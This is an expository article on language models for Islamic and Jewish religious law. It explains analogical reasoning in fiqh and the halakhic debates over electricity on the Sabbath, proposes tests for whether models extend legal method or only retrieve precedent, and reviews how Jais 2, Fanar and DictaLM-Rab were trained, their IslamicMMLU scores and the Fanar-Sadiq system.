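# Language models trained on Islamic and Jewish law, and how they answer questions without precedent

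## How Islamic and Jewish law answer a new question

Islamic and Jewish law cover worship, food, family life, contracts and much else. Muslims call the law that jurists have worked out from scripture and tradition *fiqh*, and Jews call their law *halakha*. Believers who don't know what the law requires ask a scholar, and more than a thousand years of scholars' answers now fill libraries. In the last few years, people have begun to put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Several groups have trained or equipped models specifically for religious law.

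Existing Islamic and Jewish legal texts already answer many of the questions people ask. A *novel question*, one that no authority had decided when someone first asked it, is harder. A new object does not make a question novel. For example, existing rulings on theft already cover stealing an electric car. A jurist answers a novel question by applying the tradition's own rules of reasoning, and a language model might do the same (*method extension*). Or the model might find the most similar earlier ruling and restate it (*precedent retrieval*). Both produce fluent legal prose, so telling them apart requires knowing what the jurists' method requires.

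### Who answers, and from which sources

The Muslim scholar who answers is a *mufti*, and the answer is a *fatwa*, which does not bind the person who asked for it. According to *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions on Islamic law for language models, jurists draw on the Quran, reports of what the Prophet said and did, the consensus of scholars, and analogy. Most jurists belong to a school (*madhhab*). The main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and there are several Shi'i schools. Jurists of different schools read the same texts by different methods and so reach different rulings, each valid within its school. Jurists keep close to the wording of the texts on ritual worship, but give more weight to the welfare of society on commercial dealings.

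A jurist who follows an earlier jurist's ruling practises *taqlid*. One who derives a ruling from the sources practises *ijtihad*, and the tradition ranks jurists by how much ijtihad they may practise. The Sunni scholar al-Baghawi defined ijtihad strictly. In his view, someone who repeats a ruling that the Quran or a report states outright has not practised ijtihad, because they have derived nothing.

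In Jewish law, the rabbi who decides a question is called a *posek*, and the written answer is a *responsum*. The posek works from the Torah, the Talmud (the record of ancient rabbinic argument over the law), codes such as Maimonides' twelfth-century Mishneh Torah and the sixteenth-century Shulchan Aruch, and earlier responsa. Rabbis have long disagreed about how far a predecessor's ruling should decide a case. Asher ben Yehiel, a German rabbi who moved to Spain around 1300, objected to colleagues there who decided cases directly from Maimonides' code, which gives rulings without sources or arguments.

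### Analogy and the ban on wine

When no ruling fits, the Sunni jurist's standard tool is analogy, *qiyas*. The usual illustration is wine:

1. The decided case is grape wine.
2. Its ruling is that Muslims may not drink it.
3. The reason for the ruling (*illa*) is that wine intoxicates.
4. The new case is a narcotic that the texts do not mention. It intoxicates too, so the ban carries over.

The method has three conditions. The new case must lack a clear ruling of its own, the ruling on the old case must rest on the Quran, the Prophet's reports or consensus, and the two cases must share the reason for the ruling. The third condition takes the most work. Wine is a liquid, comes from grapes, ferments and intoxicates, and a reader cannot tell from a bare prohibition which of these features is the reason for the ban. A jurist who picks the grapes will permit the narcotic, while one who picks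 intoxication will forbid it. The second jurist must also permit wine that has turned to vinegar, because vinegar does not intoxicate, and jurists do allow this when the wine has turned by itself.

Resemblance is a poor guide to whether a ruling covers a new case. The Quran (62:9) forbids trade after the call to Friday prayer, and jurists extended the ban to farm work and administration, which look nothing like a sale, because they also keep people from the prayer. Jurists have written rules for finding the reason behind a ruling, and researchers have tried to turn the search into a formal procedure, but in ordinary practice it calls for judgement.

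Whether jurists need an analogy to prohibit a narcotic depends on their school. Hanafis read the Quranic word for wine, *khamr*, as covering only certain drinks, so they need a further argument to prohibit other intoxicants. Other jurists rely on a report in which the Prophet calls every intoxicant *khamr*, so for them the text arguably covers a narcotic without an analogy.

Muslim jurists long disagreed about analogy. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school, used it freely and al-Shafi'i more sparingly. Ahmad ibn Hanbal rejected it, though the school named after him later accepted it. The Zahiri school never did, and Twelver Shi'i jurists used the intellect (*aql*) instead. Some opponents argued that only God knows what is good for people, so a jurist who supplies a reason that God did not state is guessing. Others added that every jurist would guess differently.

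Where the texts are silent, some jurists also decide by public interest (*maslaha*), which means favouring the ruling that protects religion, life, intellect, lineage or property. Malikis allow this more widely than Shafi'is do. A jurist can forbid narcotics because they damage the intellect, without drawing an analogy to wine. Jurists use custom mostly to fill in details, such as what the parties to a sale may take for granted, and Hanafis and Malikis rely on it most.

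### Electric light on the Sabbath

Rabbis also argue by comparison, and electric light is a well-documented modern example. Jewish law forbids thirty-nine categories of work on the Sabbath (Shabbat), including kindling fire and cooking. Using electrical devices is not on the list, and YUTorah's *Electricity and Shabbat* (2008) notes that the Shulchan Aruch does not mention it either. Broyde and Jachter (1991), two American rabbis who surveyed the debate, found no direct precedent in the Talmud or the medieval authorities. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *1879* recounts that Edison's bulb raised the questions of whether a Jew may switch it on during the Sabbath, given that it is not obviously fire, and whether it can replace a candle in a ritual that requires one.

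An incandescent bulb works by passing current through a thin filament until the filament glows. To decide whether turning one on breaks Shabbat law, rabbis looked to an earlier ruling about metalworking. Maimonides had ruled that heating iron in order to temper it in water is a form of kindling. His critic Abraham ben David, known as the Raavad, asked why it was not cooking instead. Either way, doing it on Shabbat breaks biblical law. Jachter (2008), in *The Prohibition of Turning On an Incandescent Bulb On Shabbat*, reports that nearly all authorities found the likeness between the smith's iron and the filament compelling. The relevant similarity was that the metal became hot enough to glow. Peninei Halakha's *Turning on Electric Lights and Appliances* acknowledges that people in the past did not normally heat metal to get light, but says that Maimonides' ruling covers heating metal for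 any useful purpose.

Some rabbis who resisted the comparison noted that a smith wants to change the metal, whereas nobody who flicks a switch cares about the filament. They concluded that the act breaks only a rabbinic rule. Shalom Schwadron, known as the Maharsham, compared the filament to the burning bush because it glows without burning up. Eliezer Waldenberg answered that Maimonides had already ruled that glowing metal counts as fire. Sefaria's *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol I* records Tzvi Pesach Frank's objection, made in writing about ritual lamps, that a bulb has neither fuel nor flame. Peninei Halakha's *Fulfilling the Obligation via Electric Lights* instead likens the filament to the wick and the electricity to the oil.

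The rabbis also had to get the physics right. Jewish law allows transferring an existing fire on festivals but not starting a new one. A few prominent rabbis once allowed switching on a bulb because they thought the glow was the moving electrons themselves, which the switch only passed along. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach (1910–1995), who studied the subject closely, pointed out that the glow comes from the wire's resistance to the current, so the switch starts a new fire each time.

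A rabbi who accepts the comparison should also accept it when it is convenient. Jachter (2020), in *Electricity and Positive Mitzvot*, names four leading authorities of the first generation who let people use electric lights as Sabbath candles.

An LED has no glowing filament, so the comparison to heated iron no longer applies. YUTorah counts LEDs among the lights that one can switch on without kindling, and Sefaria's *Why Don't We Use Electric Chanukah Menorahs?* likewise does not count "cold" Hanukkah lights as fire. Orthodox practice still forbids switching on devices in which no metal glows, so rabbis had to find another reason for the prohibition, and they have not agreed on one. The table draws on Broyde and Jachter and on Jachter (2008), in *Electricity without a Heated Filament*. People call Avraham Karelitz "Chazon Ish" after the title of his book.

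| Proposed reason for the ban | Decided case or rule behind it | Auerbach's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Making something new (Yitzchak Schmelkes) | Putting a new scent into clothes | The wearer wants the scent to stay; people switch appliances on and off all day |
| Building (Chazon Ish) | Assembling an appliance from parts | Closing a circuit is like closing a door |
| Finishing a product (Chazon Ish) | Winding a watch | Nobody "finishes" a thing a hundred times a day |
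| Sparks at the switch | Striking sparks from wood or stone | The user neither intends nor wants them |
| Extra fuel at the power station | Burning fuel | The effect is indirect and usually does not happen |
| Warming the wire (Chazon Ish) | Cooking | The user has no wish to soften the wire, and it reverts at once |

Auerbach thought that current in a wire was no different in principle from water out of a tap. He still told people not to use such appliances, because Schmelkes had already ruled, observant Jews had accepted the ban, and people might confuse one kind of light with the other. Auerbach took the method further than anyone else and still deferred to precedent, so a deferential answer from a language model does not necessarily show a failure to reason.

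The reason given for the ban matters in practice because a rabbinic ban can be set aside more easily than a biblical one, for example to treat an illness that does not threaten life. The ban is biblical if using electricity counts as building, as the Chazon Ish held, but rabbinic under Schmelkes's reasoning. In *LED Bulb*, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham holds that using an LED breaks the biblical law against building, though he acknowledges that some see no prohibition at all. *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025), a minority responsum, argues that even incandescent bulbs are permitted, because fire means a flame or a glowing coal and the bulb's heat is an unwanted by-product. The Conservative movement's law committee had already voted 17 to 2, with two abstentions, for the responsum of Nevins (2012), *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat*. The committee treats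 abstaining from lights as pious but optional, and forbids using devices that record data.

### A ruling from a book and an original ruling

Jewish law also distinguishes between repeating a ruling and making one. The distinction grew out of a rule of etiquette in the Talmud (Eruvin 62b) that bars a student from ruling in front of his teacher. OU Torah's *Ruling in Front of One's Teacher* gives Maimonides' version, in which the student may answer if he is twelve *mil* (about seven and a half miles) away from his teacher, and may speak up even in his teacher's presence to stop someone from sinning.

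Later writers credit Meir of Rothenburg, a rabbi in thirteenth-century Germany, with an exception that lets the student pass on a ruling he found in a book. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* traces the exception into the Shulchan Aruch and explains that such a student is serving as a reference rather than ruling, because an original ruling takes evaluation and produces something new. Jewish Vues would let AI pass on existing rulings but not make original ones, though whether a machine may rule is a separate dispute.

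In his commentary *Drisha, Yoreh De'ah 242.4*, available on Sefaria, Joshua Falk reports that Meir's exception covers any ruling that a student sees explicitly in the books of the Geonim, the heads of the Babylonian academies after the Talmud. Falk then raises a difficulty. On the same Talmud page, someone asks about ruling from a written text and is told that Rav Hisda would not answer even a question about an egg in a dairy dip while his teacher Rav Huna lived. One of Falk's solutions is that the bar on a student's ruling applies only in the teacher's presence. Another is that it covers matters that seem new *to the questioner*. This is easy to confuse with a lack of precedent, but a chatbot's answer may surprise the person who asked even if the ruling is five hundred years old.

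Unlike some other rabbis, Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, in the sixteenth century preferred a judge who reaches a wrong ruling through his own reasoning to one who is right only because he read the answer somewhere.

### Where a language model gets its law

In *pretraining*, developers run a model over a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. Rulings in that text affect these numbers, sometimes enough that the model can recite the rulings. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as questions paired with muftis' answers. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the results. The collection can include documents written after the model's training data ends.

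An observer cannot tell in advance from any of these designs whether a model extends a method. A model with a search tool may find the ruling on wine and then reason from it to the narcotic, much as a jurist has to find the decided case before reasoning from it. A model that searches may still restate a ruling incorrectly. Elmahjub and colleagues cite earlier research on American legal tools, which found that Lexis+ AI, a tool that uses retrieval, answered 65% of questions accurately and made things up in 17%.

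### Four tests

One can, however, say what each account predicts, and check.

One way to test a model is to ask it about a case that jurists first decided after its training data ends. For example, a user could ask about Edison's bulb when the model was trained on everything rabbis wrote up to 1878. A model that only retrieves will use whatever case looks closest, probably the oil lamp, or invent a ruling, or decline to answer for lack of grounds (*abstention*). A model that extends the legal method should find a case such as the heated iron and explain why the glow matters. Both models might well forbid the bulb, so the verdict is weak evidence of which method a model used, and most of the evidence has to come from its reasoning. If a model only retrieves, its answers across many cases should also be much worse after the cutoff date than for older cases of similar difficulty.

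This test is easy to invalidate. The model must not be able to search for the new ruling, and the question itself must be new, because a recent fatwa may address an old question. Broyde and Jachter wrote in 1991 of thousands of monographs, responsa and books on electricity, so it no longer qualifies. Test questions from classical books may have the same problem. Elmahjub and colleagues test analogy, but they built their questions from 38 foundational legal texts, and a model's training data may already contain the analogies.

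Altering a known case partly avoids this problem. The tester removes the feature on which the ruling rests and leaves the rest unchanged, so that the wine has become vinegar or an LED has replaced the filament bulb. A model that retrieves will tend to repeat the old ruling and its reason, because nearly all the words still match. A model that extends the method should not give that reason. It may still reach the same verdict, as with the LED, but it must then give a different ground, such as Schmelkes's or custom. The test also needs a control in which only an irrelevant feature changes, such as the colour of the wine, and the ruling should stay the same. Otherwise, a model that reacts to any change would pass. Existing texts already discuss vinegar and LEDs, so alterations that nobody has written about make better tests.

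Asking for the same case under two schools checks whether the model follows a particular method or a blend of them. If the model relies on retrieval, its answer will probably drift toward the school with more training text, or repeat the same argument under a different label. If it extends each school's method, the argument itself should change. Zahiris reject analogy, for example, so an answer that reasons about a new narcotic by analogy with wine is wrong about the school, even if a Zahiri would accept its verdict. For halakha, one could ask about using a new medical sensor with no hot parts on the Sabbath. The ban should be biblical on the Chazon Ish's premises and rabbinic on Schmelkes's, with different consequences for a patient who is ill but not in danger. If both schools have already published rulings on the case, though, a model can pass by reciting them.

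The last test is to ask the same question repeatedly, in fresh conversations and in different words. Models usually choose among likely continuations partly at random, so answers can vary. Where a novel case sits between several old ones, a model that retrieves precedents may cite kindling one time and building the next, depending on the phrasing. A model that applies a method should keep giving the same reason, or keep reporting the same unresolved disagreement. Passing this test is the weakest evidence of the four that a model has a method, because a model that always retrieves the same wrong precedent is also consistent. Failing it is more informative. If the reason changes whenever the wording does, one good answer is little evidence that the model has a method.

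## How Jais 2, Fanar and DictaLM-Rab learned religious law

All four tests depend on a model's training data. If the data lacks a school's rulings, the model will fail questions about that school, however well it reasons. It helps, then, that several developers have described how they trained their models.

Jais 2, Fanar and ALLaM are general models, mainly for Arabic, in which religious law is one subject among many. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi developed Jais 2 with two companies, Inception and Cerebras. The Qatar Computing Research Institute makes Fanar, and the Saudi data authority SDAIA makes ALLaM. DictaLM-Rab is a model of rabbinic Hebrew from Dicta, an Israeli centre for text analysis.

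### Religious books in the pretraining data

The Jais Team's technical report, *Jais 2* (2026), describes two models trained from scratch, one with 70 billion *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with 8 billion. The training text included 624 billion *tokens* of Arabic (a token is a word or part of one) and about 1.6 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and computer code. The team reprocessed the first Jais model's Arabic corpus and added smaller collections of dialect, poetry, literature, science, and religious texts with commentary. Experts checked and corrected the religious entries one at a time. The added collections seem to total 26 billion tokens, or about 4% of the Arabic, and the religious texts are only part of that.

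After the main training run, the team trained Jais 2 for two more passes on a new corpus that included the collections and a large share of the original data. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so Jais 2 should recite a religious book more reliably than an ordinary web page.

A Qatari team built Fanar-27B by continuing the pretraining of Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, on about 120 billion tokens selected for quality (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, *Fanar 2.0*, 2026). For the first Fanar, the team had used about a trillion tokens and trained one of its two models from scratch. They had 256 processors, and they estimated that Arabic makes up roughly 0.5% of the text on the web, against 46% for English. Much of Fanar-27B's knowledge of fiqh may therefore come from Google's pretraining. This makes it difficult to test the model on a case that is missing from its training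 data, because the Qatari team can list only the texts it added.

Dicta released DictaLM-Rab in 2023 alongside DictaLM, a seven-billion-parameter model of modern Hebrew. Dicta tuned a version of DictaLM to follow instructions but released DictaLM-Rab only as a *foundation model*, which has been pretrained but not trained further. A foundation model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a halakhic question with a ruling, another question, or a page in the style of a responsum. To build a system that answers questions, other developers would have to train DictaLM-Rab further on questions and rulings they supply. For DictaLM 2.0 in 2024, Dicta adapted an existing general model, Mistral 7B, much as the Fanar team did with Gemma.

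### How a fatwa becomes a training example

The Jais Team did fine-tune Jais 2, using more than 20 million pairs of instructions and answers. Of these, 150,890, or less than 1%, are Islamic questions. Far more are about poetry, with 427,353 examples of analysing poems and the same number of writing them.

The team attached a disclaimer about the limits of AI-generated answers to every Islamic example. Adding a disclaimer is different from declining to answer. If a model learns to attach the same warning to every religious answer, users can't tell from the warning which answers lack adequate grounds, because it applies equally to the times of prayer and to a question that no mufti has considered.

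Before training, the team used a language model to clean the fatwas. They told it to keep every attribution of a report to the Prophet, every scholarly judgement of whether the report is reliable, and every mention of a scholar, an opinion or a book. They also told it to delete every fatwa number from the questions and answers.

The instructions include a worked example in which someone asks what makes it valid to follow an imam in prayer, and what happens to a worshipper who bows before the imam does. The original answer opens by praising God and blessing the Prophet, and refers the reader to several other fatwas by number. The cleaned answer drops the opening, the references and the closing "God knows best". It keeps the Quranic verse, the Prophet's report, four conditions for valid prayer, and the blessing after the name of the Prophet's companion Anas.

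Deleting the numbers makes practical sense, because a chatbot trained on them would probably start inventing its own. But the deletion also removes links between rulings. The fourth condition, for example, is that the imam and the worshipper share the same place unless there is an excuse. The original refers to another fatwa for the details, while the cleaned version keeps the exception and drops the reference. Such references record how one decision depends on another, so the cleaned pairs give a model the conclusion and its scriptural support but fewer of the cases in between.

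The cleaning affects the training data, since the team refers readers to the same appendix for details of the cleaning when describing the training examples. In that appendix, the team also sorts 1,000 selected question-and-answer pairs by subject. The team probably selected these pairs after the cleaning, in which case they contain the same edits.

It is harder to tell whether the cleaning also removes facts about the person asking, because the question in the example is already impersonal. The first cross-reference addresses the reader with a feminine verb, which implies that a woman asked, and the cleaned answer omits this detail. But other cross-references in the same answer use the masculine, and one of the fatwa numbers is 12345, so the example is probably invented.

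Details about a questioner's circumstances can change the ruling. The team published a sample Jais 2 answer on when a traveller may shorten the daily prayers. In that answer, the permission lapses if the traveller intends to stay more than four days or has arrived in the town where their spouse lives. If the data cleaning removed such details from real questions but kept the rulings, the model would learn to connect rulings with topics rather than with the reasons for them.

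### Preference training

Developers often finish by training a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. Jais 2 and Fanar were trained with a version of this called *direct preference optimisation*, and *Jais 2* reports that ALLaM was too. It adjusts the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, measured against their probabilities before this stage. The procedure compares whole answers, so if an answer is better because it identifies the right reason for a ruling, the procedure does not single out that step.

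The Jais Team used more than 200,000 pairs of answers. It had the model respond to instructions, then gave the responses to a leading language model, which criticised them and supplied the preferred answers. The team lists the categories as general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and following instructions. If the general conversation category included religious questions, the leading model also supplied the preferred legal answers, and Jais 2 would have learned the legal positions in them as well as their style.

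Abbas and colleagues drew some of their preference data from Fanar usage logs. They also trained the model to write out its reasoning in Arabic and to check its own claims to guard against fabrication. When the model quotes the Quran, it puts markers around the quotation, and a program checks it afterwards. This should catch misquoted verses, but not correctly quoted verses that fail to support the ruling attached to them. The Qatari team's platform also sends religious questions to Fanar-Sadiq, a separate assistant that looks up texts and rulings, rather than relying on Fanar-27B alone.

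### What the developers tested

Little of the developers' own testing concerns law. Abbas and colleagues summarise Fanar's progress with eight benchmarks, none of which tests fiqh. Scores improved on all eight, including the general Arabic exam ArabicMMLU, where Fanar rose from 67.4% to 74.7%. The benchmark closest in subject to fiqh is ACVA, which covers Arab cultural values, but Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) point out in *IslamicMMLU* that ACVA's makers deliberately left out jurisprudence.

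The Jais Team tested Islamic knowledge with four multiple-choice benchmarks and did not train on any of the material that comes with them. The team says these tests measure what the model learned in fine-tuning and how well it can "retrieve Islamic knowledge learned during pretraining". This description is fair, and it means the tests measure retrieval of precedent.

Going by the category names, about 575 of the 1,000 selected pairs concern fiqh, with transactions (150), family law (140) and worship (135) the largest groups. The other pairs cover subjects such as creed, the Quran and the Prophet's life. Only 45 pairs come under "Medicine, Media & Contemporary Issues", the category most likely to include a novel question. The team needed existing answers to build the set, so even a question in this category could be new to the model only if its fatwa came out after the training data ends.

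### IslamicMMLU

Abdelaal and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh made the broadest comparison, testing 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. Their 10,013 multiple-choice questions cover the Quran (2,013), reports about the Prophet (4,000) and fiqh (4,000). Scores averaged over the three subjects ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

All the fiqh questions come from one book, al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, an encyclopedia commissioned by Al-Azhar University in Cairo. Three OpenAI models extracted 2,163 rulings on 797 topics, and a fourth checked them against the book. Another round of automated writing and checking turned the rulings into questions. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar then reviewed 213 questions and approved 207. Of the other six, three needed small changes and three were wrong, two of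 them because they assigned a ruling to the wrong school. If the sample is typical, around 55 of the 4,000 questions are wrong. Google's models hold the top two places in fiqh, though OpenAI's might have an advantage because OpenAI's models wrote the questions.

None of these questions is novel, because the book contains every answer. Abdelaal and colleagues list thin coverage of contemporary ijtihad among the benchmark's limitations. The choice of subjects also makes new problems less likely to come up, since prayer alone accounts for 34% of the fiqh questions and there is no category for commerce.

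The models had to reply with a single letter, in at most ten tokens, so the test records verdicts without reasons.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 3,200 of the fiqh questions. The remaining 800 have no single right answer. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Fiqh | Model | Fiqh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1 | DeepSeek v3.2 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.9 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.0 |
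| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | Llama 4 Scout | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.9 | Llama 4 Maverick | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | DeepSeek v3.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.5 | GPT-4 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.1 | ALLaM-7B | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | Jais-2-70B | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.4 |
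| Fanar-Sadiq | 77.4 | Fanar-C-2-27B | 59.5 |
| Fanar | 74.5 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 45.2 |

The Arabic models rank in the middle of the table or near the bottom. A model that could answer half the questions and guessed the rest would score 62.5%, and Jais 2 and ALLaM scored slightly higher than that. Fanar-C-2-27B, which appears from its name and size to be the model behind Fanar 2.0, scored lower than both. Jais 2 was also uneven across subjects, with 77.8% on reports about the Prophet and 48.1% on the Quran. This gap is hard to explain if more religious text simply produces more religious knowledge.

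### The recurring errors

Abdelaal and colleagues describe three kinds of error in fiqh. The most relevant here is confusion between schools, where the question is about one school and the model picks another school's ruling. Such errors would be expected if models retrieve the most familiar ruling, but also if they are guessing, because the wrong options in these questions are mostly other schools' rulings. The scores by school give no clear sign of a bias towards one school. Jais 2 got 69.7% on questions tagged Hanbali, 65.6% on Shafi'i, 64.0% on Hanafi and 60.3% on Maliki.

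The gap between strong and weak models is widest on questions that combine several facts, where the best model scores 87.2% and the worst 41.1%. These questions are the closest the benchmark comes to testing legal reasoning. For instance, whether leaving out part of the prayer invalidates it may depend both on how the school classifies that act and on whether the act is one of the prayer's "pillars". A model that answered correctly without having memorised the consequence would be applying a rule. The printed example, which asks what exception the Shafi'is make to their dislike of writing on graves, is less demanding because the answer, a scholar's grave, is a single fact that a reader could look up.

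The last kind of error involves comparing the schools, and the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The text gives 76.7% as the best model's accuracy, while the detailed results show 80.0% for that model and 82.9% for three others. Of the 26 scores in those results, 25 are multiples of one thirty-fifth, as they would be if each model had answered 35 comparison questions rather than the stated 780. If so, each question is worth almost three percentage points, and the results are weak evidence of which models compare schools well.

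The 800 questions without a single right answer test whether a model favors one Sunni school. Each has four correct options, one for each school. One asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. The Hanafis say that she can, and the other three schools say that she can't. A model with no leaning should choose each school about a quarter of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash came very close to this, that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and that the Arabic models chose the Hanafi answer 32–33% of the time. They suggest that the Arabic models learned this from Gulf texts, which they believe mostly follow Hanafi law. That explanation is odd, since official religious institutions in Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali.

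The statistics are also doubtful. After correcting for having tested 26 models, the paper finds a significant leaning only in Claude Opus 4.5, with a chi-squared value (a measure of how far counts depart from an even split) of 16.06. Yet if GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer to 35.6% of 800 questions, its value would be at least 48. Either the shares are wrong or the test used far fewer questions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the figures are weak evidence that any model favours a school.

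### Why the specialised models trail

The top general models are probably much larger, which is the obvious explanation for their lead. But Jais 2 has ten times as many parameters as ALLaM, and their fiqh scores differ by only a tenth of a point.

Abdelaal and colleagues think that training on a lot of Arabic is not enough, and that a model also needs religious material or a way to look things up. This fits Fanar-Sadiq, which can search and does best of the Arabic systems. It fits Jais 2 less well, because the Jais Team added religious books and some 150,000 religious questions to its training data, and it still finished 23rd of 26.

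Jais 2's religious training material may not have suited IslamicMMLU, which tests knowledge of what particular schools hold. Jais 2's printed answer on shortening prayers mentions no school. It calls the practice a concession to travellers and states the conditions. One of IslamicMMLU's sample questions is about how the schools differ on this practice, and the correct answer is that they disagree about whether it is an obligation, a firmly established custom of the Prophet or a concession. A model trained on many answers like Jais 2's would learn one of the three positions as though it were the whole law. It could then be useful to someone who wants a quick ruling and still do badly in an exam on comparative law.

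Tuning may also matter because IslamicMMLU counts any reply in the wrong format as a wrong answer. Format errors can lower scores sharply. In another of the Jais Team's tests, on Arab cooking, the general model Qwen3-8B scored 5.3% on questions with five options. Guessing would have earned 20%, so ignorance of cooking alone can't explain the score. Format errors might also help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in fiqh than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the paper attributes this to weak comparative reasoning.

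The models differ in size, data and tuning, so comparing their scores can't separate the effects of the three. A better experiment would train two copies of one model on data that differs only in its religious material, then give both the same legal questions. The cooking test offers a rough approximation. The first Fanar's 9-billion-parameter model is Google's Gemma 2 with further Arabic training, and the Jais Team tested both. On the test's questions about religious dietary and fasting rules, Gemma 2 scored 28.3% and Fanar 14.1%. Both scores are close enough to guessing that the drop may mean little, but the Arabic training did not improve the score.

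To answer those dietary questions, a model has to apply a religious rule to the contents of a dish, which is closer to a jurist's work than recalling what the Malikis say about ritual washing. Jais 2's larger version had the best overall score of the open models on the cooking test, at 79.0%, and was better than any other at identifying which region a dish comes from. On religious compatibility it scored 50.0%, the same as the much smaller ALLaM, while Gemma 3 scored 82.6%. The category is small (the percentages are consistent with 92 questions), but a gap of more than 30 points is too wide to attribute to chance. *Jais 2* acknowledges the weakness.

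A new dish does not raise a new legal question, just as the theft of an electric car does not. Questions about new dishes are therefore easier than questions without precedent, but Jais 2 did poorly on them after being trained on religious texts and fatwas. Gemma 3, the general model on which the Qatari team built Fanar-27B, did well.

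## Fanar-Sadiq and other assistants that answer from retrieved rulings

Fanar-Sadiq, which can search, did best of the Arabic systems on IslamicMMLU's fiqh questions, so searching probably helps with settled law. Whether it also helps with unsettled questions depends on what the program does when no existing ruling answers them.

The Qatari team built Fanar-Sadiq to replace an assistant that, according to Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), handled questions through a single search pipeline. Their paper, *Fanar-Sadiq*, describes each module of the new design and reports roughly 1.9 million uses in less than a year. Users rated 6,441 answers and liked 77.4% of them.

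### One question, step by step

The Fanar chat service first sends a question such as "What is the ruling on music in Islam?", one of the team's samples, to a small classifier that separates religious questions from others. The team trained this classifier on 2.13 million queries labelled by a larger model, and it sorted 94.4% of 1,716 test queries correctly.

The Fanar language model then assigns the question one of nine labels: legal rulings, Quran text, general Islamic knowledge, greetings, alms calculations, inheritance calculations, supplications, the calendar, and prayer times. There is no label for new questions. The model also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5, a fallback program compares the question with stored examples of each type and picks the closest. On 705 real user questions, the model's labels matched those of human annotators 90.1% of the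 time. GPT-5 (89.3%) and Gemini (89.7%) did about as well without special preparation. The label determines which module answers, and the question about music gets the label for legal rulings.

To find relevant documents, the rulings module uses an *embedding model* to convert the question into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, then looks for stored texts with similar numbers. It keeps the closest 12 by default and discards any with a similarity below 0.3, where a perfect match scores 1. The collection includes the Quran, reports about the Prophet, classical law books, modern fatwas and scholarly articles. The paper gives the collection's size as more than 50,000 documents in one place and more than 500,000 in another.

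Fanar drafts an answer from these documents. Its instructions are to state the scope of the ruling, keep the ruling separate from the evidence, and acknowledge uncertainty when sources conflict. They also rank the sources, with the Quran first, then reliable reports about the Prophet, then consensus, then analogy. To quote a verse exactly, the model can call a tool that returns the stored text, so it doesn't have to rely on memory.

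The model marks its claims with numbered tags. Once the draft is finished, a program matches each tag to a retrieved document and prints the list of references. Abbas and colleagues also mention verifying answers, but the steps they describe for legal rulings only match tags to documents and do not check whether a document supports the claim that cites it.

### The calculators for alms and inheritance

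Questions that need arithmetic are handled separately. Another of the team's sample questions is how much *zakat*, the yearly alms that Islamic law requires, is due on 100 grams of gold. The language model picks out the asset and the amount, and an ordinary program calculates what is due. The program sets the threshold at the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, whichever is lower, and charges 2.5% on wealth that reaches it. An owner with no debts owes the price of 2.5 grams of gold.

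The calculator's rules contain legal choices that people made in advance. The lower threshold makes more people owe alms, and the team follows scholars who prefer it because it benefits the poor. The calculator also covers Bitcoin and Ethereum, which no classical jurist discussed. A person had to decide that cryptocurrency counts as wealth on which alms are due, and the program applies that decision to every user.

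The inheritance calculator assigns the fixed shares that the Quran gives to certain relatives, distributes what remains, and adjusts the shares if they don't add up to the estate. Where the Sunni schools disagree, it returns the competing distributions side by side. To check it, the team collected 887 inheritance fatwas from the website IslamWeb and had GPT-5 compare the calculator's results with the muftis'. They matched in 802 of 883 cases, or 90.8%. The figure fell to 84.5% in a second run that used a different set-up to extract and judge the cases.

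### Scores on five test sets

Abbas and colleagues compared Fanar-Sadiq with six language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Fanar-Sadiq and three of them.

| Test set | Questions | Fanar-Sadiq | Fanar-2-27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PalmX (Islamic culture) | 1,000 multiple-choice | 85.5 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| QIAS (inheritance) | 1,000 multiple-choice | 72.2 | 63.5 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
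| IslamTrust (ethical principles) | 406 multiple-choice | 94.2 | 83.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| ISLAMICFAITHQA (short facts) | 3,810 open | 65.4 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| FatwaQA (law and finance) | 2,000 open | 65.1 | 44.5 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Average | | 76.5 | 62.4 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

The inheritance result is odd for a system with its own inheritance calculator. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the calculator gets the shares right but that the system then makes mistakes in matching them to one of the listed options.

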